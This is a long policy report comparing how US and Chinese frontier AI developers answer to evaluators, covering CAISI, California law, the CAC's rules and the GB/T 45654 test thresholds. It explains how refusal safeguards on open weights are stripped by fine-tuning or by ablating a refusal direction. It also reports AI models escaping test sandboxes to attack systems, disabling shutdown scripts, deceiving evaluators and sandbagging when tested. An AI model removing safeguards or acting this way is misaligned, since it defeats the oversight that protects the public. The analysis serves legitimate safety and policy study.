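# Chinese Frontier AI Developers and Outside Evaluation: Is There a Distinct Risk?

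## What does it mean for an AI developer to answer to an evaluator?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A few companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models. An evaluator is a body, other than the developer's own product team, that tests such a model for dangerous abilities or weak protection against misuse. Some evaluators are government bodies, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Others are private organisations that developers invite or hire.

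Some analysts argue that frontier models built in China pose a distinct risk because no outside evaluator can demand access to them, check their developers' safety claims or require corrections. That argument depends partly on facts about China and partly on what it means to "answer" to an evaluator. American developers answer to evaluators in some ways and hardly at all in others, so comparing Chinese companies with an imagined American lab under close supervision would be misleading.

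### The Chinese developers

Six companies come up most often. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund and became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), which makes GLM, are both in Beijing. MiniMax, in Shanghai, releases models under its own name. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, runs the Doubao chatbot. ByteDance has mostly kept its strongest models closed, while the other five have released many of theirs as open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can download, run and modify.

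By mid-2026 the best of these models were close enough to the American ones that people disagreed about the size of the gap. Axios reported in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* that GLM-5.2 had drawn comparisons with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on agentic work (long tasks that a model carries out in steps, using software tools). David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months. Others doubted that Chinese companies had the chips to compete at the very top. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese developers may well have very good models that they have not shown anyone. Outsiders cannot settle that by testing the released models.

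### Tests, safeguards and system cards

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or can act outside human control. DualChem, which the company Scale AI built in partnership with CAISI, is a fairly typical example. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes it as a set of 600 chemistry questions, on topics such as molecular design and synthesis, whose answers could be used for good or harm. Experts chose the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. DualChem is meant to measure "uplift", the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. Scale keeps the questions private so that models cannot learn them in training.

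Scale ran about 30 frontier models through the test. They were right about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67%. More surprisingly, the models usually answered even the questions they classed as potentially dangerous, and Scale found no sign that they refused more often when the risk was high and the benefit low. The scores are best read as a measure of relevant knowledge, because correct answers to written questions don't show that a novice could use the model to make a weapon in a laboratory.

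The result about refusals concerns safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters and monitoring a developer uses to stop a model from assisting with harm. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore them. Evaluators usually test ability and safeguards separately, because a capable model with strong safeguards and a weak model with none require different responses.

Agents are harder to test than chatbots. In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, gave the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only whether the booking went through will miss a serious mistake the agent made on the way, so the tester needs the record of every step.

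Developers report their own tests in a system card, a published account of one model's tests and risks. The developer chooses what goes into it. A system card is stronger evidence if an outside body ran some of the tests, and stronger still if it ran them before release. This pre-deployment testing needs the developer's cooperation because the model is still only on the developer's machines.

Access before release also matters because a model can do harm while it is still being tested. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two models under test, one of them unreleased, had broken out of an isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). An evaluator who got access to the unreleased model only on its release day would have first examined it after the attack.

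### Why safeguards do not hold on open weights

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly standard program that combines them with the user's text. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, which changes the weights. It can also filter the model's inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious accounts, and shut them down.

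Published weights don't include the developer's filters or monitoring, so whoever runs the model decides whether to install new ones. The weights do retain the effects of refusal training, but a user can undo it in two well-known ways.

One way to remove a model's safeguards is fine-tuning, which means continuing its training on new examples, in this case harmful requests paired with helpful answers. Each training step shifts the weights slightly to make such answers more probable. A few examples can be enough because the model has already learned the relevant chemistry or hacking. Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples for less than $0.20. They used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, where the company could at least see the data and close the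 gap, whereas nobody can monitor how people fine-tune weights they have downloaded.

The other way needs no training. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, fed models a batch of harmful requests and a batch of harmless ones and recorded the models' internal states, which are long lists of numbers, or vectors. Subtracting the average state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones gives a vector that tracks refusal. Scaled to length one, call it r. The researchers then replaced each weight matrix W that writes into the model's internal state with

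W′ = W − r rᵀW,

which removes from the matrix's output whatever part points along r. The altered model can no longer represent "refuse this" in the usual way, and it mostly complies. The method worked on 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and did little damage to their other abilities.

A developer can make it harder for users to get dangerous help from an open-weight model, for instance by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. For an ordinary open-weight model, though, a test of refusals shows how the model behaves as released and gives little idea of what a determined user can get from it. An evaluator who cares about such users has to remove the safeguards before testing.

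Open weights also limit what a correction can achieve. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security policy essay on Chinese models, points out that no prohibition can recall a model from the servers onto which people have downloaded it. The developer can publish a safer version, but the old one remains in use. Licence terms do little to change this. Moonshot requires companies that sell access to its Kimi K3 model and have revenue above $20 million over twelve months to sign a separate agreement, but this commercial condition does not affect what a private user does to the weights.

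The same openness helps evaluators, who need nobody's permission to test a published model. CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, according to Just Security. The French developer Mistral treats openness as a safety measure in itself. It told Axios, for *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, that openly scrutinised models are a check on a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe. That is a fair point about scrutiny after release, but it does not help with a model that turns out to be dangerous once it is already public.

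### Four senses of "answering"

"Answering to an evaluator" can mean at least four things:

- Access: the developer lets an outside body test the model before release.
- Legal duty: a law obliges the developer to submit to testing or to disclose risks and incidents, and someone can penalise a refusal.
- Publication: the results come out, from the developer or the evaluator, in enough detail for others to judge them.
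- Consequence: when a test goes badly, the developer has to change the model or withhold it.

Access, publication and duty do not always occur together. In CAISI's early test of R1, DeepSeek provided no access and had no duty. The results were not published promptly either. According to the essay, whose writer was working on AI diplomacy at the State Department at the time, the Commerce Department held them for months because its leadership could not decide what to do with them. A developer can also publish a long system card without giving any outsider access to the model. An evaluator may have excellent access while the developer remains free to ignore its findings.

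### What American developers have agreed to

In the United States, CAISI gets access to developers' models through voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in August 2024, when CAISI had another name. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and it had already renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported in *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The agreements provide for government evaluations before public release and for joint research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

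An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 built on this without making it compulsory. It encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to a model for 30 days before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). By 3 August officials had settled the details of voluntary tests of hacking ability, but the White House did not immediately explain which metrics it would use or how it would report the results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). Five weeks later a coalition was still asking the president to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). So American developers may be giving the government a good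 deal of access under terms that the public cannot read.

UK AISI, which has operated since 2023, also has no statutory power to demand a model and depends on what developers agree to share. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Until 2026, UK AISI's published assessments of individual models covered only American systems, according to Just Security, and Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to receive one.

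Access is less useful when the evaluator is weak, and CAISI has had a poor year. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISI receives $10 million annually, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, his successor resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been filling in. The government has also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear political pressure could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think closeness to the president might bring it money and standing.

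Private evaluators have meanwhile gained ground. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers embed outside evaluators, which means letting them work inside the company with something like a researcher's view of its models. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match it. By mid-November OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations, which ITPro sets out in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*:

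- Apollo Research gets selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data and records of flagged behaviour, to judge whether a model could covertly work against its developer and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR runs two assessments, on alignment and on monitoring, of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards).
- Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
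- Goodfire studies models while they are still in training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

This is much deeper access than a government tester gets from a few weeks with a finished model, and it extends to models the company has not released. One of the two models that attacked Hugging Face during testing was unreleased. But the companies can limit these evaluators' access and do without their evaluations, as the Associated Press observed.

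### What American law requires

Congress has passed no law requiring developers to submit models for testing. CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), can write testing guidelines but cannot make them binding, though Just Security notes that such guidelines sometimes become contract terms for government suppliers. The European Union's AI Act applies to both American and Chinese companies when they offer models in Europe.

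The binding rules come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, tell the state about critical safety incidents and publish a report with each new frontier model. That report must cover the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar duties on safety plans and incidents, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois also has a frontier AI law. The Californian and New York laws therefore create a legal duty in the sense above, but they mostly require publication and give evaluators no right of access.

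In October 2026 the federal government tried a firmer approach. Anthropic had told the State Department that one of its models, while under test, had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form. Officials processed none of them. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force then announced that all AI companies must disclose and remedy such incidents, calling this a national security obligation. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported the announcement. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) notes that the task force named no penalty or means of enforcement. It is therefore hard to say yet whether the mandate binds anyone.

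Courts can also make a developer answer for its conduct. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws. He wants a judge to order changes in the company's practices and to make it give up profits from the conduct he calls risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified. If Bonta wins, OpenAI will be legally required to change its practices, but only after an accident has already caused harm.

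### What follows a bad result

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and see that the company fixes the problems. The signatories concede that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. The Western Journal quotes much of the text in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

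On paper the accord covers access and consequence, but the companies control how it is applied. They pick their own auditors, since the accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and by November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. The accord has still had some effect, as OpenAI cited it as one reason for its four agreements with evaluators.

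Government guidance from October follows the same pattern. NIST and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in training and evaluation, including the use of independent auditors. They also advise developers to start or resume a run only when the company's own leadership is satisfied with the risk assessment, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

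For some years, the closest thing to a guaranteed consequence was several developers' promise to pause development if a model reached a specified danger threshold before adequate safeguards were ready. Anthropic dropped its pledge in February 2026 when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Outside reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned such commitments, Axios reported. The group has a long-standing position in this debate, but the evidence that Anthropic changed its policy does not depend on the institute's judgement.

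American developers do best on publication. They issue long system cards, and several outside evaluators publish on their models. The government has published less consistently. By Just Security's count, CAISI has released five reports on Chinese models since January 2025, yet in August 2026 members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing its safety reports.

### The strong and the weak form of the claim

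The strongest claim about Chinese developers is that they answer to no evaluator at all. Just Security comes close to this when it contrasts American developers, who test rigorously and document at length, with Chinese developers who "do neither". Taken literally, the claim would be false if Chinese companies published serious test results for even some of their models, or if any body in China, public or private, examined models before release and could block them.

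The weak form of the claim is that no Western evaluator has access to Chinese models before release, or authority over the companies that make them. This is much easier to defend, but the American record weakens it somewhat. CAISI has no authority over OpenAI either, only an agreement that OpenAI signed voluntarily. The difference in access is therefore whether a company has volunteered it. The difference in authority is narrower than it first appears. It lies with state legislatures and courts, which can compel disclosure from an American company and perhaps order it to change its conduct. Private evaluators in both countries lack these powers.

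The claim that Chinese developers answer to none of "their evaluators" is also ambiguous. The phrase may refer to the bodies that test their models, which now include CAISI and UK AISI. Those bodies can download Kimi K3 and publish what they find, and Moonshot need not reply. It may refer to evaluators the companies have engaged themselves, as OpenAI has engaged METR. Or it may refer to China's own testers and regulators, in which case the claim has to be judged by what those institutions do. A reader who accepts the claim in the first sense may end up believing it in the third. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main regulator of public AI services there, is the first body to check, because a regulator that can keep a model off the market would be enough to disprove the strong form of the claim, whatever it tests for.

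## What must Chinese developers show their own government?

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can keep a chatbot off the Chinese market. According to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, which draws on Reuters, Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months in 2023 while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI, then released several major products once the rules took effect that August.

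Those rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, are still the core of the system. The CAC issued them jointly with six other bodies, including the ministries for industry and public security. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) sets out the main duties. Article 17 covers services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, a description broad enough to include any general chatbot. The provider must pass a security assessment before launch and register its model with the regulators. To pass, it must show that the model meets the principles in Article 4, which require it to uphold core socialist values, avoid discrimination, deal fairly in commercial settings, respect individual rights, and be adequately transparent and reliable.

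Companies had filed 663 models with the CAC by 1 December 2025, according to a People's Daily figure cited in *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026). So a Chinese body reviews models before they reach the public in China and can block them, which disproves the strong form of the claim about Chinese developers. This does not show whether the review would catch a model that could help someone build a weapon.

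### Before the launch

The Interim Measures set goals without numerical thresholds, which appear instead in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. This standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so it is not binding by itself. But according to its introduction, it is meant to support filing, registration and testing, so a developer that wants the CAC to accept its filing has good reason to follow it. Three of the six developers in this report, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax, helped draft it, alongside universities, the national computer emergency team and a research institute of the public security ministry. Such involvement is common in standards work, but it may help explain why a competent company can meet the thresholds.

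A developer that follows the standard starts by checking its training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, it checks a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy" information, it must not use the source. It samples again after collection and then filters everything it has kept. Reviewers check at least 4,000 items of each type of data (text, images and so on), and at least 96% must be clean. In an automated check of at least a tenth of the data, at least 98% must be clean.

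Next comes training. The developer must treat the safety of the model's answers as one of its main measures of quality, and it must regularly inspect the model for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. It compiles a list of at least 10,000 forbidden or suspicious keywords and updates it weekly. It also writes three banks of test questions, which it updates monthly:

- at least 2,000 questions that probe for all the risks on the standard's list,
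- at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer,
- at least 500 questions that the model should not refuse.

The last question bank is meant to stop a model from passing by refusing everything sensitive. It must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health.

The developer then tests the model and prepares the service. It needs staff to monitor the service, a channel for complaints, and a rule for suspending users who keep entering illegal content. If it trains on what users type, they must be able to opt out within about four clicks.

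The developer is the main tester. The standard applies to service providers, though regulators and third-party testing bodies may use it as a reference. Its predecessor, a February 2024 technical document also titled *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, likewise describes its users as providers "carrying out safety assessments". After an important update, the company repeats the assessment in-house. The methods in the standard's appendix read like instructions to an inspector, who reviews records, interviews staff and puts questions to the model, but the inspector may be a company employee. Unless the regulator uses its own question bank, the company can also write easy test questions.

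Publication is the weak part of this arrangement. The company must tell users about the service's limitations and summarize the models and algorithms behind it, but it doesn't have to publish the test scores it gives the regulator. American system cards are selective, but outsiders can read them.

### Passing and failing

A model must meet three thresholds. For the main one, reviewers draw at least 1,000 questions at random from the bank of 2,000 and read the model's answers. At least 90% of the answers must contain none of the listed risks. An automated check on at least 1,000 questions must reach the same pass rate. Reviewers then draw at least 300 questions from each of the other two banks. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and may refuse no more than 5% of those it should answer.

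No official scores are public, but Cui and colleagues ran something close to the main test on 20 models. They used 2,100 questions from a public benchmark written by Fudan University and one of the standard's drafting bodies, and added 203 of their own about the Chinese constitution. Three AI models judged the answers by the standard's criteria, and legal experts corrected their judgments.

Z.ai's GLM-4.7 gave acceptable answers 91.6% of the time. On a draw of 1,000 questions, that would mean 84 bad answers, and GLM-4.7 would pass because the limit is 100. A small, older DeepSeek model scored 86.4%, which would mean 136 bad answers, so it would fail. Another draw would typically move either score by about one percentage point, or 10 answers, so GLM-4.7's margin is narrow. Each model would also have to refuse at least 285 of 300 questions from the refusal bank and no more than 15 of 300 from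 the bank of questions it should answer.

Judging whether an answer is bad is partly a matter of opinion. Three legal experts independently marked 249 of the answers, and their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A fixed pass mark of 90% is less exact than it sounds if the people applying it disagree that much.

The pass mark also applies to all the risks combined. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions contains 50 on one particular risk, the minimum for each of the most serious risks. A draw of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A model could answer all 25 badly and still pass if it gave no more than 75 bad answers to the other questions. It could also miss every question on that risk in the refusal test, because about 12 of the 300 questions would concern it and the model may miss 15. This is tolerable for content problems, where an occasional rude or biased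 answer does limited damage. It would be a poor design for biological weapons, where a single useful answer may do serious harm.

### What the questions are about

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- Content against "socialist core values" (8): inciting subversion of the state or the socialist system; endangering national security or harming the national image; separatism; terrorism or extremism; ethnic hatred; violence, obscenity or pornography; false and harmful information; anything else prohibited by law.
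- Discrimination (9): by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health, or on other grounds.
- Commercial violations (5): infringing intellectual property, breaching business ethics, disclosing trade secrets, unfair competition, and others.
- Violations of individual rights (7): harm to someone's physical or mental health, unauthorised use of their likeness, damage to their reputation or their honour, breaches of privacy, misuse of personal information, and others.
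- Poor answers in sensitive services such as medicine or finance (2): grossly inaccurate content, and content that is merely useless.

The standard sets a minimum number of questions for each risk, and a minimum number of keywords for some risks. Adding these up shows how much testing each group must receive.

| Group | Risks | Main test questions | Refusal questions | Keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
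| Political and public-order content | 8 | 400 | 160 | 1,600 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | 180 | 900 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Individual rights | 7 | 140 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor answers in sensitive services | 2 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Catastrophic risk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Developer's choice | – | 870 | 160 | 7,500 |
| Minimum total | 31 | 2,000 | 500 | 10,000 |

Political and public-order content accounts for 400 of the 1,130 main questions that the standard allocates, so the common description of Chinese AI testing as censorship fits about a third of them. The other 730 concern harm to consumers and other individuals, if discrimination counts as such a harm. Some of the 400 cover content that American companies don't want from their models either, such as the promotion of terrorism or ethnic hatred. Political content does get more attention per risk, and most of the allocated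 keywords.

Foreign models do fairly well on this kind of test. In Cui and colleagues' study, 5 of the 11 foreign models met the compliance threshold, including Claude and GPT models. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was widest on constitutional questions and socialist core values, and narrower on commercial matters.

The standard allocates no questions to catastrophic risk. Its list of 31 risks doesn't mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, hacking, or a model acting outside human control. A regulator could interpret a few of the risks, such as endangering national security or the catch-all for illegal content, broadly enough to cover a recipe for nerve gas. A developer could also use some of its 870 free questions to ask about weapons, but it can meet every numerical requirement in the standard without asking any such questions. Because the test consists of questions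 and answers, it would in any case provide little evidence of what an agent does over several hours with access to a computer.

### Models outside the rules

These duties attach to a service, which leaves three kinds of model outside them.

On its plain wording, the standard does not cover a developer that only releases a model's weights. It defines a generative AI service as the provision of generated content to the public, and a provider as someone who offers that service through an interactive or programmable interface, roughly an app or an API. A company that uploads weights for others to download does neither, so the duty would fall on whoever later builds a public service in China on those weights. The standard's rules for models that run on a user's own device assume a product that the provider controls. The provider must activate the service through official channels, install a security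 module and push updates, none of which happens when someone simply downloads the weights.

The Interim Measures also do not cover internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company. Article 2 explicitly excludes companies that develop or use generative AI without providing it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese developer could therefore run a powerful unreleased model for months without filing anything under these rules, even one at the stage OpenAI's models had reached when they attacked Hugging Face.

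The same article excludes services offered only abroad. A company that sells API access to customers in Europe but does not offer the model to users in mainland China has no duty to register it there.

In practice the gap is smaller than this suggests, because all six developers run chatbots in China and so have to deal with the CAC anyway. The main test also scores the model's output before any external filter is applied, so developers have to train the model itself to behave well. Foreigners who download the weights also benefit from that training, until someone removes the refusal training. But the assessment comes before a Chinese launch, and a model could first become dangerous at some other point.

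### Agents, malware and the Cybersecurity Law

Newer rules come closer to covering the dangers that worry foreign evaluators, but so far most are either worded in general terms or still in draft.

China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 to add provisions on AI. According to Zhang and colleagues, these cover risk monitoring, assessment and security oversight, as well as support for using AI in cyber defence. They give regulators a stronger legal basis than the Interim Measures, which are only departmental rules. But they mainly commit the state to strengthening its oversight, and do not specify any tests developers must run or capabilities they must report.

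The guidelines on AI agents are more specific. In May 2026 the CAC, the state economic planner and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. According to Outlook India, the policy calls on developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, and at recovering from it. Developers also have to protect agents against poisoned data and manipulated algorithms. Users should know what an agent has decided by itself and keep the final say. But a requirement to get better at detection is hard to enforce unless someone specifies how much detection is enough.

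China has begun to draft a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which would bind developers in a way that GB/T 45654 does not. Brian Tse, head of the safety research group Concordia AI, told Reuters it would be the first of its kind in the world. Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, said on 1 September that particular vigilance was needed against frontier models bypassing sandboxes (isolated test environments) and attacking real systems.

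Draft export controls of October 2026 extend to AI-driven malware tools, which shows some official concern about what attackers can do with AI. But export controls govern who may receive something abroad, and don't by themselves require anyone to test a model before release. Their effect on frontier developers would depend largely on whether a general-purpose model that is good at writing malware counts as a malware tool. If it did, publishing its weights worldwide would be hard to reconcile with the controls.

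### The AI Safety Governance Frameworks

Official Chinese thinking about extreme risks is easiest to follow in the three AI Safety Governance Frameworks. They come from National Technical Committee 260, the cybersecurity standards committee that also administers GB/T 45654. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the committee China's most influential AI standards body.

National Technical Committee 260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, released on 9 September 2024, already contained a loss-of-control scenario. It said that no one could rule out a future AI obtaining resources by itself, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power.

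Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. Jiang (2025), in China Daily, describes it as a move from a fixed list of risks to managing AI over its whole life cycle, which the committee attributed to technical advances "beyond expectation". The loss-of-control scenario became more specific, now beginning with a sudden leap in the AI's intelligence, and preventing loss of control became a governing principle. Zhang and colleagues note that the frameworks up to this point had also covered the spread of biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons and the misuse of open-source models.

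National Technical Committee 260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is the most interesting of the three for anyone who tests models. The committee released it on 14 September 2026, under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Under the heading of behaviour that departs from expectations, it lists models that take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, bypass security, deceive evaluators, hide their true abilities and refuse users' instructions. A boxed passage gives reported cases in which models altered or disabled the script meant to shut them down. Other models detected that they were in a test, then deliberately performed worse or covered up what they had done. Others broke out of their test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores, which sounds very like the attack on Hugging Face. The committee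 concludes that such behaviour threatens the validity of safety testing.

So the committee has said in an official document that evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) is a problem. The committee is also fairly even-handed about open and closed models. It criticises closed models because their makers design the safeguards alone and outsiders can hardly audit them, and open models because users can remove the safeguards and no one can repair every copy. The criticism of closed models would apply to ByteDance as much as to OpenAI.

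None of this is binding on developers. Zhang and colleagues describe the first two versions as non-binding guidance. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry said the third "sets out recommendations", so version 3.0 imposes no duties tied to a model's capability. A developer would break no rule in the framework by releasing a model that turns out to hide its abilities.

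The framework contains the beginnings of such a rule. It grades risks by where people use an AI system, how many use it and how intelligent it is. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, says there are five grades. It says the framework is meant to shape national standards, which then shape rules for each industry, after which companies grade their own systems. The obvious way to require the strictest tests for the most capable models would be to tie those tests to the intelligence criterion. But intelligence is only one of three criteria, and the framework covers many concerns besides catastrophic risk. OhmyNews lists cognitive warfare, threats to cultural diversity and limits on carbon emissions among them. The committee even counts foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they can cut off the supply of chips.

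### Could the CAC test for catastrophic risks?

Zhang and colleagues argue that China could build catastrophic-risk testing on what it already has. Its regulators require assessments before release, have set numerical thresholds in a standard, and expect companies to keep monitoring afterwards. China's emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The researchers propose that regulators require each frontier developer to maintain a frontier safety policy. The policy would commit the developer in advance to particular dangerous-capability evaluations, thresholds, and the safeguards it will add if a model crosses one. They think this would fit the prevention and monitoring phases of China's existing emergency law.

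There is decent evidence that the CAC can make companies comply, and the best is the delayed launches of 2023. Mills (2026) reports in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* that the CAC also sanctioned two ByteDance apps, Jianying and Jimeng AI, this year for breaking its rules on labelling AI-generated content. The CAC is evidently willing to act against a large developer, at least over labelling.

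The content rules may also have changed the models. Cui and colleagues tested a sample of Chinese and foreign models with jailbreak prompts that gave the model a dangerous persona and forbade it to refuse. The Chinese models' compliance with the content standard fell from 97% to 91%, while the foreign models' fell from 89% to 61%. The samples were small and the models differed in age and size, so regulation may not be the cause. But we would expect this result if developers train their models heavily to pass the required tests.

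Even so, moving from content testing to catastrophic-risk testing is a bigger step than Zhang and colleagues suggest. They say the thresholds in GB/T 45654 show a willingness to impose "capability-based" standards, but a score of 90% on that test measures how well a model behaves, not how much harm it could help with once someone removes its safeguards. Almost any company can write 2,000 questions about discrimination and separatism, but testing for help with a pathogen or a cyberattack takes specialists, secret questions and, for agents, realistic computer environments. The CAC would also have to intervene earlier. Its current power depends on a company launching a public service in China, whereas a test for catastrophic risks would need to come before the company releases the weights and, for some risks, before it uses the model internally.

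A government that can delay a whole industry's products for months could probably overcome these practical obstacles, but so far there is no evidence that it wants to. The committee wrote about self-replicating AI in September 2024, but the list of risks in GB/T 45654, issued seven months later, includes nothing of the sort. When the authorities began work on a new safety benchmark in July 2026, their concerns included data leaks and hallucinations (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reports that a major state-affiliated think tank gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. CAICT, a government-affiliated institute, runs broader tests, but it invites companies to register for them, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.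 Zhang and colleagues say they are proposing something else because current measures mainly address content and security harms.

Pressure for more is growing inside Chinese institutions. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November 2026 report from an expert programme of the World Internet Conference, recommended evaluating models for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. Its contributors came from many organisations, including Alibaba Cloud, MiniMax and CAICT, but it does not represent any institution's official position.

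Regulators may also enforce the rules less strictly than the numbers in them require. The American translators of the Standardization Administration of China's text think it is unclear how far regulators can enforce even its stricter existing measures, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. A dangerous-capability evaluation would probably take a developer longer than anything now in the standard. The mandatory standard on agents will be the first real indication of whether regulators are prepared to make developers spend that time. It could require developers to test whether an agent can escape its sandbox and to withhold it from release if it does, or it could require only logs, permissions and a way for the user to intervene.

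## Who in China tests models for catastrophic risks?

The CAC does not require anyone to test whether a model could help build a biological weapon or escape human control. Several Chinese organisations run such tests anyway. They differ widely in who backs them, how they get access to the models and how much they publish.

| Organisation | Backing | Access | What it tests | Names the models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
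| CnAISDA | Network with government support | None of its own | Nothing, as of 2025 | – |
| CAICT | Industry ministry | Companies register | Coding security, hallucinations, agents | Mostly not |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State | Released models | Seven large-scale risks | Yes |
| Concordia AI | Non-governmental | Released models | Cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, loss of control | Names the developers |
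| Fangcun AI | Private company | Public interface | Behaviour of agents | Yes |

As far as the public record shows, none of the five can stop a release.

### CnAISDA

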